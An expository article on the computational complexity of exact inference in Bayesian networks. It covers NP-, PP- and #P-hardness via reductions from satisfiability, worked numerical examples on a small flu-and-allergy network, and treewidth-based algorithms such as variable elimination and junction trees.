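# The computational complexity of Bayesian network inference and learning, and why exact results matter for explainable models

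## Bayesian networks, the questions put to them, and how difficulty is measured

A Bayesian network compactly describes a probability distribution over many variables. It consists of a directed graph, in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct dependence, and a table of conditional probabilities for each node. Engineers build these networks from expert knowledge or learn them from data, and then query them. A physician, for example, can enter symptoms and test results to get the probability of a disease. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) lists other uses, including weather forecasting, economic modelling and theories of human vision.

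Every number in a Bayesian network has a stated meaning, which makes these models attractive to people who want reasons for a machine's conclusions. But a readable model is of limited help if computing with it takes too long. No known method is fast on every input for computing a probability from a network, finding the network that best fits a data set, or working out what a given conclusion depended on. These tasks become feasible under certain restrictions, many of them on the shape of the graph.

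### From a graph to a distribution

The arrows of the graph may not form a directed cycle, so following them never leads from a variable back to itself. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow into it, and its table holds one probability distribution for each combination of the parents' values. To get the probability of a complete assignment x₁, …, xₙ, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

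P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The chain rule of probability factors any joint distribution into a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable given all the variables before it. The network conditions each variable xᵢ only on its parents. This assumes that once the parents' values are known, the other earlier variables carry no further information about xᵢ.

The assumption saves a great deal of storage. A full table over n two-valued variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers, whereas in a network a two-valued variable with k two-valued parents needs only 2ᵏ. Thirty such variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, compared with 1,073,741,823 for the full table. The saving comes entirely from missing arrows. If one of the thirty variables had all the others as parents, its table alone would need more than 500 million numbers.

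A four-variable network is enough to show the arithmetic. Season influences both flu and allergy, and either can cause congestion. The numbers are invented.

| Variable | Parents | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Season S (1 = winter) | none | P(S=1) = 0.5 |
| Flu F | S | P(F=1 given S=1) = 0.2; P(F=1 given S=0) = 0.05 |
| Allergy A | S | P(A=1 given S=1) = 0.1; P(A=1 given S=0) = 0.4 |
| Congestion C | F, A | P(C=1 given F, A) = 0.95 for (1,1); 0.8 for (1,0); 0.7 for (0,1); 0.1 for (0,0) |

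These tables hold nine numbers, where the full joint table would need fifteen. Suppose a patient turns up congested, and nobody has recorded the season or tested for anything. The observation C=1 is the evidence, and the physician wants the posterior probability of flu, meaning its probability given that evidence. The direct method lists every complete assignment that agrees with the evidence:

| S | F | A | Product, with C=1 | Probability |
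|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.0720 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.0280 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0360 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.0120 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.1330 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.0285 |

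The four rows with flu add up to 0.103 and all eight rows to 0.3285, so P(F=1 | C=1) = 0.103/0.3285 = 0.314. This is about two and a half times the probability of flu before the observation, which was 0.125, but flu is still less likely than not.

Eight rows are manageable, but each further unobserved variable doubles the number. With a hundred variables and one observation, there would be 2⁹⁹ rows, about 6 × 10²⁹. The network's description is short, but this method expands it into all of those rows.

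### The questions

Users put five main questions to a network, or to the data behind it:

- Posterior: how probable is a given value of a variable, given the evidence?
- Most probable explanation (MPE): which joint assignment to all the unobserved variables is likeliest, given the evidence?
- MAP: which joint assignment to a chosen subset of the unobserved variables is likeliest, with the rest summed out?
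- Learning: which graph and which tables fit a data set best?
- Explaining a decision: which facts about the case account for the output?

The names of the second and third vary between authors. Kwisthout warns that MPE, MPA and MAP may or may not refer to the same problem. Some authors call the third partial or marginal MAP.

### Polynomial time, reductions and NP

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) states the convention that a Bayesian network's size is the total size of its probability tables. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The row-by-row method above does not run in polynomial time, because each added variable doubles the number of steps.

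Many problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind, in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can verify in polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

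The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a given formula true. The formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". In the restricted version 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

Theorists compare problems by reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then also solve A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all. Nearly all specialists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but the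 question is open. Any statement that an NP-hard problem has no fast algorithm depends on this belief.

### Counting, majorities and oracles

NP is too small a class for Bayesian networks, because computing a posterior requires summing over many assignments rather than finding one good one. For example, the NP question about the formula "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" is whether any assignment satisfies it. Three of the eight assignments do, and finding that number is a counting problem. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of the problems that count how many certificates a checker for an NP problem accepts.

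Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count above zero means "yes", and there is strong evidence that it is much harder. Toda proved that the entire polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes with NP near the bottom, reduces to #P (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Nobody has proved that #P problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of the algebraic counterpart, which states that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a matrix function that is #P-complete to evaluate. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* that the result does not carry over to ordinary computation because circuits there may be more powerful.

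PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P. Its standard problem, MAJSAT, is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. For the formula above the answer is no, because only three of the eight assignments satisfy it. Kwisthout gives a short reduction showing that PP is at least as hard as NP. The reduction adds a new variable x₄ to make the formula "the old formula or x₄". Of the sixteen assignments, the eight with x₄ true all satisfy the new formula. A majority therefore requires at least one more, with x₄ false, and such an assignment exists exactly when the old formula is satisfiable. Here there are three, so eleven of the sixteen assignments satisfy the new formula and the answer is yes.

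Random sampling can settle a majority question with few samples when the margin is wide. In PP, however, the margin may be a single assignment, which with fifty variables is one in about 10¹⁵. The number of samples needed to detect so small a margin grows with the square of the number of assignments, so checking every assignment would be faster. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes*, contrast PP on this point with BPP, the class of problems for which a randomised algorithm has a wide enough margin to give a reliable answer after a modest number of repetitions. Theorists regard BPP as tractable and PP as intractable.

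The last of these classes, NP^PP, is defined using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from some class in one step. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if the checking procedure could call an oracle for PP. Its standard problem is to decide, for a formula whose variables are split into two groups, whether some assignment to the first group lets a majority of assignments to the second satisfy the formula. In the example, with x₁ alone in the first group, the answer is yes, because when x₁ is true, three of the four assignments to x₂ and x₃ satisfy the formula. MAP has the same structure, since it searches over assignments to the chosen variables and, for each one, sums over the rest.

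### When a parameter is small

Problems that are hard in general are often easy on some instances, and parameterised complexity studies which ones. Each instance comes with a number k that measures some feature of it, such as the size of the solution sought. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a power of the input size, where f may be exponential or worse but the power does not depend on k.

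*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) illustrates the difference with two graph problems. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find k nodes that together touch every edge. An algorithm can pick an edge that no chosen node touches. One of its two ends must be in the solution, so the algorithm tries both and repeats. After k choices there are at most 2ᵏ branches, and each takes little time to follow. For k = 10, that is at most 1,024 branches, however large the graph. In Clique, the Facebook problem, the task is to find k nodes that are all joined to one another, and trying every group of k nodes takes time of order nᵏ. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about 10²³ groups of ten. Here the parameter k is in the exponent of the input size, and nobody knows how to remove it.

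The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique by a reduction in which the new parameter may depend on the old one but not on the size of the input. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it in this way. If FPT ≠ W[1], no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Molter compares the role of this assumption in parameterised complexity to that of P ≠ NP in the classical theory. Both assumptions are unproved and widely believed.

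P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT but would allow one whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. To get sharper lower bounds, researchers had relied since 1999 on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026 OpenAI proved ETH false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) times a polynomial, which is below 2^(cn) for every fixed c once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments.

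The consequences are limited. For instance, the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It does not refute P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1], but ETH would have implied both, so refuting ETH removes one reason for believing them. Lower bounds derived from ETH have lost that justification but may still be true, and Molter recovers a number of them, some in a slightly weaker form, from FPT ≠ W[1].

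### What a hardness result rules out

If a question about Bayesian networks is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no single algorithm answers it in polynomial time on every network. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) write in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that NP-hardness implies this, "no more, no less." A vendor whose software accepts any network therefore cannot promise all customers fast exact answers.

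NP-hardness does not determine how difficult a particular network is, how slow the hard cases are, or how often they occur. The congestion example belongs to a family of problems that is hard in general, but a table of eight rows is enough to solve it. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about, and such solvers exist. Conversely, an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee need not be faster in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in today's practical solvers, which has no comparable guarantee.

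A hardness proof is therefore a good reason to look for what the tractable cases have in common. Kwisthout calls a parameter a source of complexity if the problem is tractable when that parameter is bounded but not when it is unbounded. For computing posterior probabilities, the best-studied such parameter is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

### An explanation is a query too

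Complexity matters for explanation because giving reasons is itself a computational problem. Suppose a decision-support system reports that the congested patient probably does not have flu, and the physician asks whether knowing the season would change that. The system must compute two more posteriors, one for each season. If she asks the same about twenty unobserved two-valued variables taken together, the direct method needs 2²⁰ posteriors, over a million. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, observes that summing out the unobserved variables hides which of them mattered, turns the user's question into formal problems, and proves them intractable in general. A network that gives fast predictions may not give fast explanations. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, show that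 MAP remains NP-complete on polytrees, graphs with no cycle even when one ignores the arrows, although the posterior and the MPE are easy to compute there.

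## The cost of computing a probability exactly

Listing every row, as in the congestion example, answers any query about a Bayesian network but takes exponential time. How much a better method could save depends partly on what the user wants to know. For a value x of some variable, and evidence e whose probability is not zero, there are three versions of the inference problem:

| Version | Question | Complexity |
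|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Is P(x given e) greater than 0? | NP-complete |
| Threshold | Is P(x given e) greater than a given number q? | PP-complete |
| Value | What is P(x given e)? | #P-hard, and #P-complete up to a division |

A "yes" to the possibility question has a short certificate. One complete assignment, such as winter, flu, no allergy and congestion, is enough to show that a congested patient may have flu. Its four table entries are 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. None is zero, so the assignment can occur. Checking it takes one look-up per variable, so the problem is in NP.

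A physician might prescribe an antiviral only when a congested patient's probability of flu exceeds 0.3. A single assignment can't show that this threshold is met, because the rows with flu must make up more than 30% of the total probability of all rows with congestion. In a large network, both totals may be sums over exponentially many rows, and nobody knows of a short certificate that could replace them.

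### From a formula to a network

Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. The reason, as Huggins explains, is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem, so a general method for inference would solve every such problem. A small 3-SAT formula with four variables and three clauses shows how the encoding works:

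(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

The network has a fair coin for each variable, a node for each clause, and a chain of "and" nodes that combines the clauses two at a time. The last node in the chain, Y, is the output.

| Node | Parents | Table |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄ | none | true with probability 1/2 |
| K₁ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | false if all three are false, otherwise true |
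| K₂ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | false if X₁ and X₃ are true and X₂ is false, otherwise true |
| K₃ | X₂, X₃, X₄ | false if X₂ is true and X₃ and X₄ are false, otherwise true |
| B | K₁, K₂ | true if both are true, otherwise false |
| Y | B, K₃ | true if both are true, otherwise false |

Every table except those for the coins contains only zeros and ones, so the four coins determine all the other values. Each of the sixteen possible outcomes has probability 1/16. K₁ is false in two of them, because X₄ may be either true or false. K₂ is false in two others, and K₃ in two more. B is therefore true with probability 12/16 and Y with probability 10/16, so the formula has exactly ten satisfying assignments.

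The same holds for any formula φ with n variables. A complete assignment to the network has probability 2⁻ⁿ if the clause and "and" nodes have the values that the coins dictate, and probability 0 otherwise. Adding up the assignments in which Y is true gives

P(Y = true) = (number of assignments that satisfy φ) / 2ⁿ

The clauses in the example share variables, so they are not independent and we cannot multiply their probabilities to get this number. Each clause holds with probability 7/8, and (7/8)³ is about 0.670, whereas the correct answer is 0.625. If no two clauses shared a variable, multiplying would be correct and the problem would be easy.

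The reduction is valid only if the network is not much larger than the formula. With n variables and m clauses, the coins need n table rows, the clause nodes 8m and the "and" nodes 4(m − 1). That makes 36 rows in the example, and 48,996 for a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses. The total stays low because the "and" nodes form a chain. A textbook exercise, *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, includes a hint to use one node for the conjunction of all the clauses. If written out in full, that node's table needs 2ᵐ rows, about 10³⁰ for a hundred clauses, and the translation no longer takes polynomial time.

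### One network, three hardness results

P(Y = true) is greater than zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast algorithm for the possibility question would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which makes the question NP-hard and, with the certificate above, NP-complete. The question is hard even when no variables have been observed, because the query involves no evidence.

Multiplying P(Y = true) by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas is #P-complete, so computing the value of a probability is #P-hard. This result is stronger than Cooper's theorem, which concerns whether a solution exists, and it is usually cited to Roth's 1996 journal article. That article grew out of a conference paper, *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993), which proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for some very simple kinds of formula.

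For the threshold version, Kwisthout and de Campos reduce from the majority problem MAJSAT. Their construction, which they credit to Park and Darwiche, has a fair coin for each variable and a node for each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula. Each operator node's table is the truth table of its operator. Their example, "not (x₁ or x₂), or not x₃", becomes three coins and four operator nodes. Five of the eight assignments satisfy it, so the top node is true with probability 5/8 and the answer for q = 1/2 is yes. Since MAJSAT is PP-complete, the threshold question is PP-hard.

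This proof needs formulas of arbitrary form. Akmal and Williams showed in 2021 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula, so the network with clause nodes does not establish hardness at q = 1/2, though it does at other thresholds. A standard translation turns any formula into 3-SAT form without changing the number of solutions, but it adds a variable for each operator, so a majority of the original assignments becomes a tiny fraction of the larger set.

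The PP-completeness of threshold inference is usually credited to *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, by Littman, Majercik and Pitassi. The paper connects inference in belief networks, an older name for Bayesian networks, with a version of satisfiability for problems that involve chance.

In practice the threshold and value versions are about equally hard, because a fast method for one gives a fast method for the other. Anyone who knows the value can compare it with q, and anyone who can answer threshold questions can use them to find the value. In the four-variable example, P(Y = true) must be one of the seventeen fractions from 0/16 to 16/16. Asking whether it exceeds 7/16 eliminates about half of them, and each further question eliminates about half of the rest, so five questions are always enough. For a formula with n variables, n + 1 are enough.

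### From a network back to a count

The reductions show that exact inference is at least as hard as counting, and it is also no harder. Strictly, it is not in #P, because that class contains only functions whose values are whole numbers, and a probability is usually a fraction. Kwisthout and de Campos say that it is in #P "modulo normalization". Replacing the tables with coin tosses shows what this means.

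Suppose every table entry is a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ for some whole number b. Each two-valued node gets b fair coins of its own, which are read as a binary number r between 0 and 2ᵇ − 1. The node is true exactly when r is less than 2ᵇ times the table's probability of "true" given its parents' values. The node then has the right distribution and is a fixed function of its parents and its coins. A node with more than two values works the same way, with the range of r cut into more pieces.

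Suppose a network has only two nodes, season and flu. The probability of winter is 4/8, and the probability of flu is 2/8 in winter and 1/8 otherwise. Each node gets three fair coin flips, which have eight possible results, so the network has 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely outcomes. Four of the season node's results give winter, and in winter two of the flu node's results give flu, so 4 × 2 = 8 outcomes have both. Another 4 × 1 = 4 outcomes have flu outside winter. The probability of flu is therefore 12/64, and the posterior probability of winter given flu is 8/12, since the 64 cancels.

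In general, a network of N nodes uses Nb coins, and

P(x and e) = (number of coin outcomes that produce x and e) / 2^(Nb)

A program can check in polynomial time whether x and e hold in a single outcome by going through the nodes from parents to children. The numerator, which counts the outcomes that pass this check, is therefore a #P function. A posterior is the ratio of two such counts, one for x together with e and one for e alone. Exact inference is #P-complete in the sense that it takes two counts and a division, and is at least as hard as every problem in #P. A program that counts the solutions of logical formulas can therefore serve as an inference engine.

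*The Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (2016) uses much the same separation to specify networks. It describes a network of two-valued variables with a set of independent random variables and a set of logical equivalences, then examines how the computational complexity of inference depends on the logical language allowed in the equivalences.

Coins cannot reproduce a probability such as 0.2 exactly, because it is not a multiple of any 2⁻ᵇ, but dice can. All the entries of the congestion network are multiples of 1/20, so one twenty-sided die for each of its four nodes gives 20⁴ = 160,000 equally likely outcomes. Congestion occurs in 52,560 of them, and congestion with flu in 16,480, so the ratio is 0.314, as before. Kwisthout and de Campos treat arbitrary fractions the same way, turning a random step with probabilities 1/5, 1/7 and 23/35 into 35 equally likely branches. They then replace the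 branches with enough coin flips to cover them all and reject the leftover outcomes. Five coins have 32 outcomes, so twenty could stand for the faces of the die and the program would reject the other twelve. The number of accepted outcomes stays the same, and only the divisor changes.

A similar argument places the threshold question in PP. A problem belongs to PP if some randomised polynomial-time procedure accepts with probability above one half exactly when the answer is yes. Kwisthout and de Campos construct such a procedure by sampling the network from parents to children and then accepting with a probability that depends on the sample. They spell out the case without evidence and note that the case with evidence is analogous. For the question whether P(flu given congestion) exceeds 0.3, suitable acceptance probabilities are:

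- 0.57 if the sampled patient has congestion and flu
- 0.47 if the patient has congestion but no flu
- 0.5 if the patient has no congestion

The gaps of 0.07 above one half and 0.03 below it cancel exactly when 30% of congested patients have flu, because 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03. With the actual tables, the procedure accepts with probability 0.103 × 0.57 + 0.2255 × 0.47 + 0.6715 × 0.5 = 0.500445, which is above one half, so the answer is yes. Running the procedure is a poor way to find the answer in practice, because distinguishing 0.500445 from 0.5 takes millions of runs.

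### Which assumption the hardness needs

If P ≠ NP, none of the three versions has a polynomial-time algorithm. Possibility is the threshold question with q = 0, and computing the value also shows whether it is zero, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold or the value would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Even if P = NP, counting might still be hard, and the #P- and PP-hardness results imply that exact inference would then be hard too.

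All three hardness results hold even if the exponential time hypothesis is false. The reductions translate formulas into networks in polynomial time, and no step assumes anything about how long 3-SAT takes.

The refutation slightly weakened some experts' confidence in P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his own confidence from 97% to 95% when the refutation appeared, and raised it to 96% after Anthropic's proof about the permanent.

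### Restrictions that do not help

Exact inference can be hard even when every variable has two values and every node has few parents and children. The 3-SAT network already has only two-valued variables and at most three parents per node. Splitting each clause node into two "or" nodes, one for the first two terms and one that adds the third, reduces the maximum to two parents. If a variable occurs in many clauses, a chain of nodes that each copy the previous node's value can pass it along, so that no node has more than two children. These changes enlarge the network only modestly and leave the distribution of Y unchanged. Restricting the layout of the graph can also fail to make inference easy, since *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* describes a technique that narrows the range of graphs needed in Cooper's proof.

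Kwisthout and de Campos cite Roth's 1996 article for a still simpler family of hard networks. These networks have two layers, with coins on top and two-parent "or" nodes below, and no negations. For example, if there are three coins, with one "or" node for X₁ and X₂ and another for X₂ and X₃, both "or" nodes are true in five of the eight outcomes. In any network of this kind with n coins, multiplying the probability that all the "or" nodes are true by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions of a formula whose clauses have the form "x or y". Roth proved that counting solutions is intractable for formulas without negation, even when the clauses are very small and each variable occurs very few times.

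The probability is always above zero in these networks, because making every coin true makes every "or" node true. The possibility question is therefore trivial, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the probability. Roth notes this contrast for formulas with two-variable clauses in general. An algorithm can determine in linear time whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is hard.

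Removing the zeros and ones from the tables, which may also look artificial because few real dependences are so strict, does not make the value easy to compute. It does make the possibility question trivial again, because every assignment then has some positive probability. Suppose that each of the five non-coin nodes in the 3-SAT example takes the wrong value with probability 1/256. The chance that any of them does so is at most 5/256, or about 0.02, so P(Y = true) stays within 0.02 of 10/16. Without errors the probability would be a multiple of 1/16, so rounding to the nearest sixteenth recovers the ten solutions. For larger formulas the error probability has to shrink exponentially with n, but it can be written in only about n binary digits, so the tables remain of polynomial size.

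All these restrictions are local. They limit the form of a single node or the number of its neighbours, but the nodes can still connect in any pattern. In the 3-SAT example, X₂ and X₃ are both parents of all three clause nodes, so the graph has loops and the clauses cannot be handled separately. Limiting the overall shape of the graph is more effective. Kwisthout and de Campos list polytrees and networks of bounded treewidth as cases in which the threshold question is in P.

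## Treewidth and the algorithms that exploit it

Listing all eight rows for the congested patient repeats work. The factor 0.95, for congestion with both flu and allergy, appears in one row for winter and in another for the rest of the year. Adding the products of the other factors in those two rows, then multiplying by 0.95, gives the same total in fewer steps. Variable elimination applies this rule to a whole network. It takes one variable at a time, multiplies only the tables that contain it, and sums it out. The size of the intermediate tables depends on the shape of the graph, and treewidth is the measure of shape that predicts it.

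### Eliminating one variable at a time

To find P(F given C=1), the algorithm starts from four tables. P(S) has two entries, P(F given S) and P(A given S) have four each, and the congestion table shrinks from eight entries to four because C is fixed at 1.

| Step | Tables to multiply | Product | Result after summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum out S | P(S), P(F given S), P(A given S) | over S, F, A: 8 entries | g(F, A): 4 entries |
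| Sum out A | g(F, A), P(C=1 given F, A) | over F, A: 4 entries | h(F): 2 entries |

The first step gives g = 0.02 for flu with allergy, 0.105 for flu alone, 0.23 for allergy alone and 0.645 for neither. The second entry, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6. Multiplying the four entries by 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 gives 0.019, 0.084, 0.161 and 0.0645. Summing out allergy leaves h = 0.103 for flu and 0.2255 for no flu. Dividing 0.103 by their sum, 0.3285, gives 0.314, as before.

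The saving is trivial with four variables. But in a chain of 100 two-valued variables, each the parent of the next, every step uses a table with only four entries. Finding the distribution of the last variable therefore takes about 400 entries in total, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ in the full joint table.

The order of elimination affects the amount of computation but not the answer. Suppose C is unobserved and the physician wants P(C). Eliminating S, then F, then A never requires a table of more than eight entries. Eliminating A first means multiplying P(A given S) by P(C given F, A), which produces a sixteen-entry table over all four variables, as large as the full joint table. Hamid and Braun (2026), in *On Probabilistic Inference Through Parametric Tensor Decomposition in Base Tensor Networks*, define treewidth as the width that an optimal elimination order achieves.

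### Reading the cost off the graph

We can predict the table sizes from the graph alone. The first step is to build the moral graph by joining every two parents of a common child and then dropping the arrows. Parents are joined because a node's table contains the node and all its parents. The congestion network has the edges S–F, S–A, F–C and A–C, and moralising adds F–A.

Summing out a variable corresponds to joining all its remaining neighbours in the moral graph to one another, then deleting it. The new table covers exactly those neighbours. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is summed out, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. In the congestion network, S and C have two neighbours each, while F and A have three. Starting with S gives width 2 and starting with A gives width 3. No order has width below 2, because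 S, F and A are all adjacent to one another, so whichever of them is summed out first still has the other two as neighbours. The treewidth is therefore 2.

Treewidth can be defined equivalently through triangulation, which adds edges to a graph until every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord, an edge between two nodes that are not next to each other on the cycle. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest clique in the triangulation that makes this clique as small as possible. Subtracting one gives a tree a treewidth of 1. The only four-node cycle in the congestion network's moral graph is S–F–C–A, and it already has the chord F–A, so no edges need to be added. The largest cliques, {S, F, A} and {F, A, C}, have three nodes each, so the treewidth is again 2.

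The 3-SAT network with four coins, three clause nodes and two "and" nodes needs additional edges. Eliminating Y and then X₄ adds none, but B's remaining neighbours are K₁, K₂ and K₃, so eliminating B joins K₃ to K₁ and K₂. The network's treewidth is 4. K₁ and K₂ have the same parents, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and a common child, B, so these three parents and two clause nodes are all adjacent to one another and the treewidth can't be lower. The largest table needed has 2⁵ = 32 entries, compared with 512 for the full joint table.

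A third definition groups the variables into overlapping sets, or bags, and arranges the bags as a tree. Every variable must be in some bag, the two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of this tree decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one. Krone (2026), in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, explains how to build a tree decomposition from an elimination order. Each variable forms a bag with the neighbours it has when it is eliminated, and that bag is linked to a later one that contains those neighbours. Minimising the width of an order is therefore the same problem as minimising the width of a decomposition.

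The cost follows directly. If no variable has more than w neighbours when its turn comes, each product covers at most w + 1 variables. With d values per variable, it has at most d^(w+1) entries, and n variables need at most about

n · d^(w+1)

entries in total. The number of multiplications is only a small multiple of this, since each table enters just one product. For 100 two-valued variables and width 5, the bound is 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 entries, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the full joint table. Doubling the number of variables at the same width doubles the work, and so does raising the width by one. For a fixed number of values per variable, inference is thus fixed-parameter tractable in the treewidth. Replacing the sums with maxima gives the MPE at a similar cost, though MAP can stay hard even at small treewidth.

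### Keeping the work for later queries

Variable elimination computes one posterior and discards its intermediate tables, so a physician who also wants the probabilities of allergy and winter would have to run it twice more. A junction tree avoids this by storing the tables in a tree decomposition whose bags are the maximal cliques of the triangulated graph. *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues) credits Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) with showing that inference takes polynomial time when the moral graph has bounded treewidth.

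The junction tree of the congestion network has two nodes, {S, F, A} and {F, A, C}, linked by the variables they share, F and A. The left node stores the product of P(S), P(F given S) and P(A given S), and the right node stores P(C given F, A). Each table has eight entries. The algorithm passes a message, a table over F and A, in each direction. The message to the right is g, from the elimination above. The message to the left, when C=1, is the table with entries 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1.

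Once each node has multiplied in the message it received, each entry in its table is the joint probability of the evidence and one combination of the node's variables. In the left table the winter entries add up to 0.1455, so the posterior probability of winter is 0.1455/0.3285 = 0.443. In the right table the allergy entries add up to 0.18, so the posterior probability of allergy is 0.548. If the next patient has no congestion, g can be reused and only the other message changes, to 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of flu is now 0.022/0.6715 = 0.033.

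In a larger tree, the messages run from the leaves to a chosen root and back. These two passes are enough to compute the posterior of every variable.

### Parents, polytrees and edges

A node with k parents forms a clique of k + 1 nodes in the moral graph, so the graph's treewidth is at least k. Rosenkrantz and colleagues illustrate this with a star in which every arrow points to the centre. The undirected star is a tree with treewidth 1, but moralising joins all the parents. If there are 30 parents, the moral graph is a clique of 31 nodes with treewidth 30, and for two-valued variables the centre's probability table has over a billion rows. Reversing the arrows gives every outer node a single parent, so moralising adds no edges and the treewidth falls to 1.

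Both stars are polytrees, so a polytree can have a large treewidth. A polytree's treewidth equals the largest number of parents of any node. Posteriors are still easy to compute on polytrees, because the large tables count towards the size of the input. Networks that are not polytrees can also have a small treewidth. For example, the congestion network has a loop and a treewidth of only 2.

A network can have few parents per node and few edges overall and still have a large treewidth. One example is a k × k grid of binary variables in which each node has an edge to the node on its right and another to the node below. No node has more than two parents and no table has more than eight entries, yet the treewidth is k. A 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 variables and 3,120 edges, about twice as many edges as a tree on the same variables. The network's tables hold fewer than 13,000 numbers in total, but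 eliminating its variables row by row requires tables over 41 variables, with 2⁴¹ or about 2.2 trillion entries each.

### Finding a good order

Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so the time and memory inference needs depend partly on a second hard problem, though a milder one. Bodlaender showed in 1996 that for any fixed width, an algorithm can find a decomposition of at most that width, or establish that none exists, in time linear in the number of nodes. However, the time grows so steeply with the width that programs rarely use the method. Korhonen's 2021 algorithm is faster, but it only guarantees a width of at most 2k + 1 when the treewidth is k. For k = 20 with binary variables, that could mean tables of 2⁴² entries where 2²¹ would be enough.

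In practice, most programs rely on simple rules. The minimum-degree rule eliminates the variable with the fewest remaining neighbours, and the minimum-fill rule eliminates the one whose removal adds the fewest edges. A poor elimination order can make the tables much larger. *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026) reports a width of 54, computed by the solver DAOOPT, for a 40 × 40 grid used in a competition. Row-by-row elimination achieves a width of 40, so the largest table under the solver's order is 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times larger than necessary.

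Exact methods are an option when a network will serve many queries, because the order has to be found only once. Krone extends an approach that translates the question "is there an order of width at most w?" into a logical formula and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest w that works. Krone speeds this up with safe separators, which are sets of nodes that split the graph when removed and can be turned into cliques without raising the treewidth. The solver can then handle the parts separately, and the largest of their treewidths is the treewidth of the whole graph.

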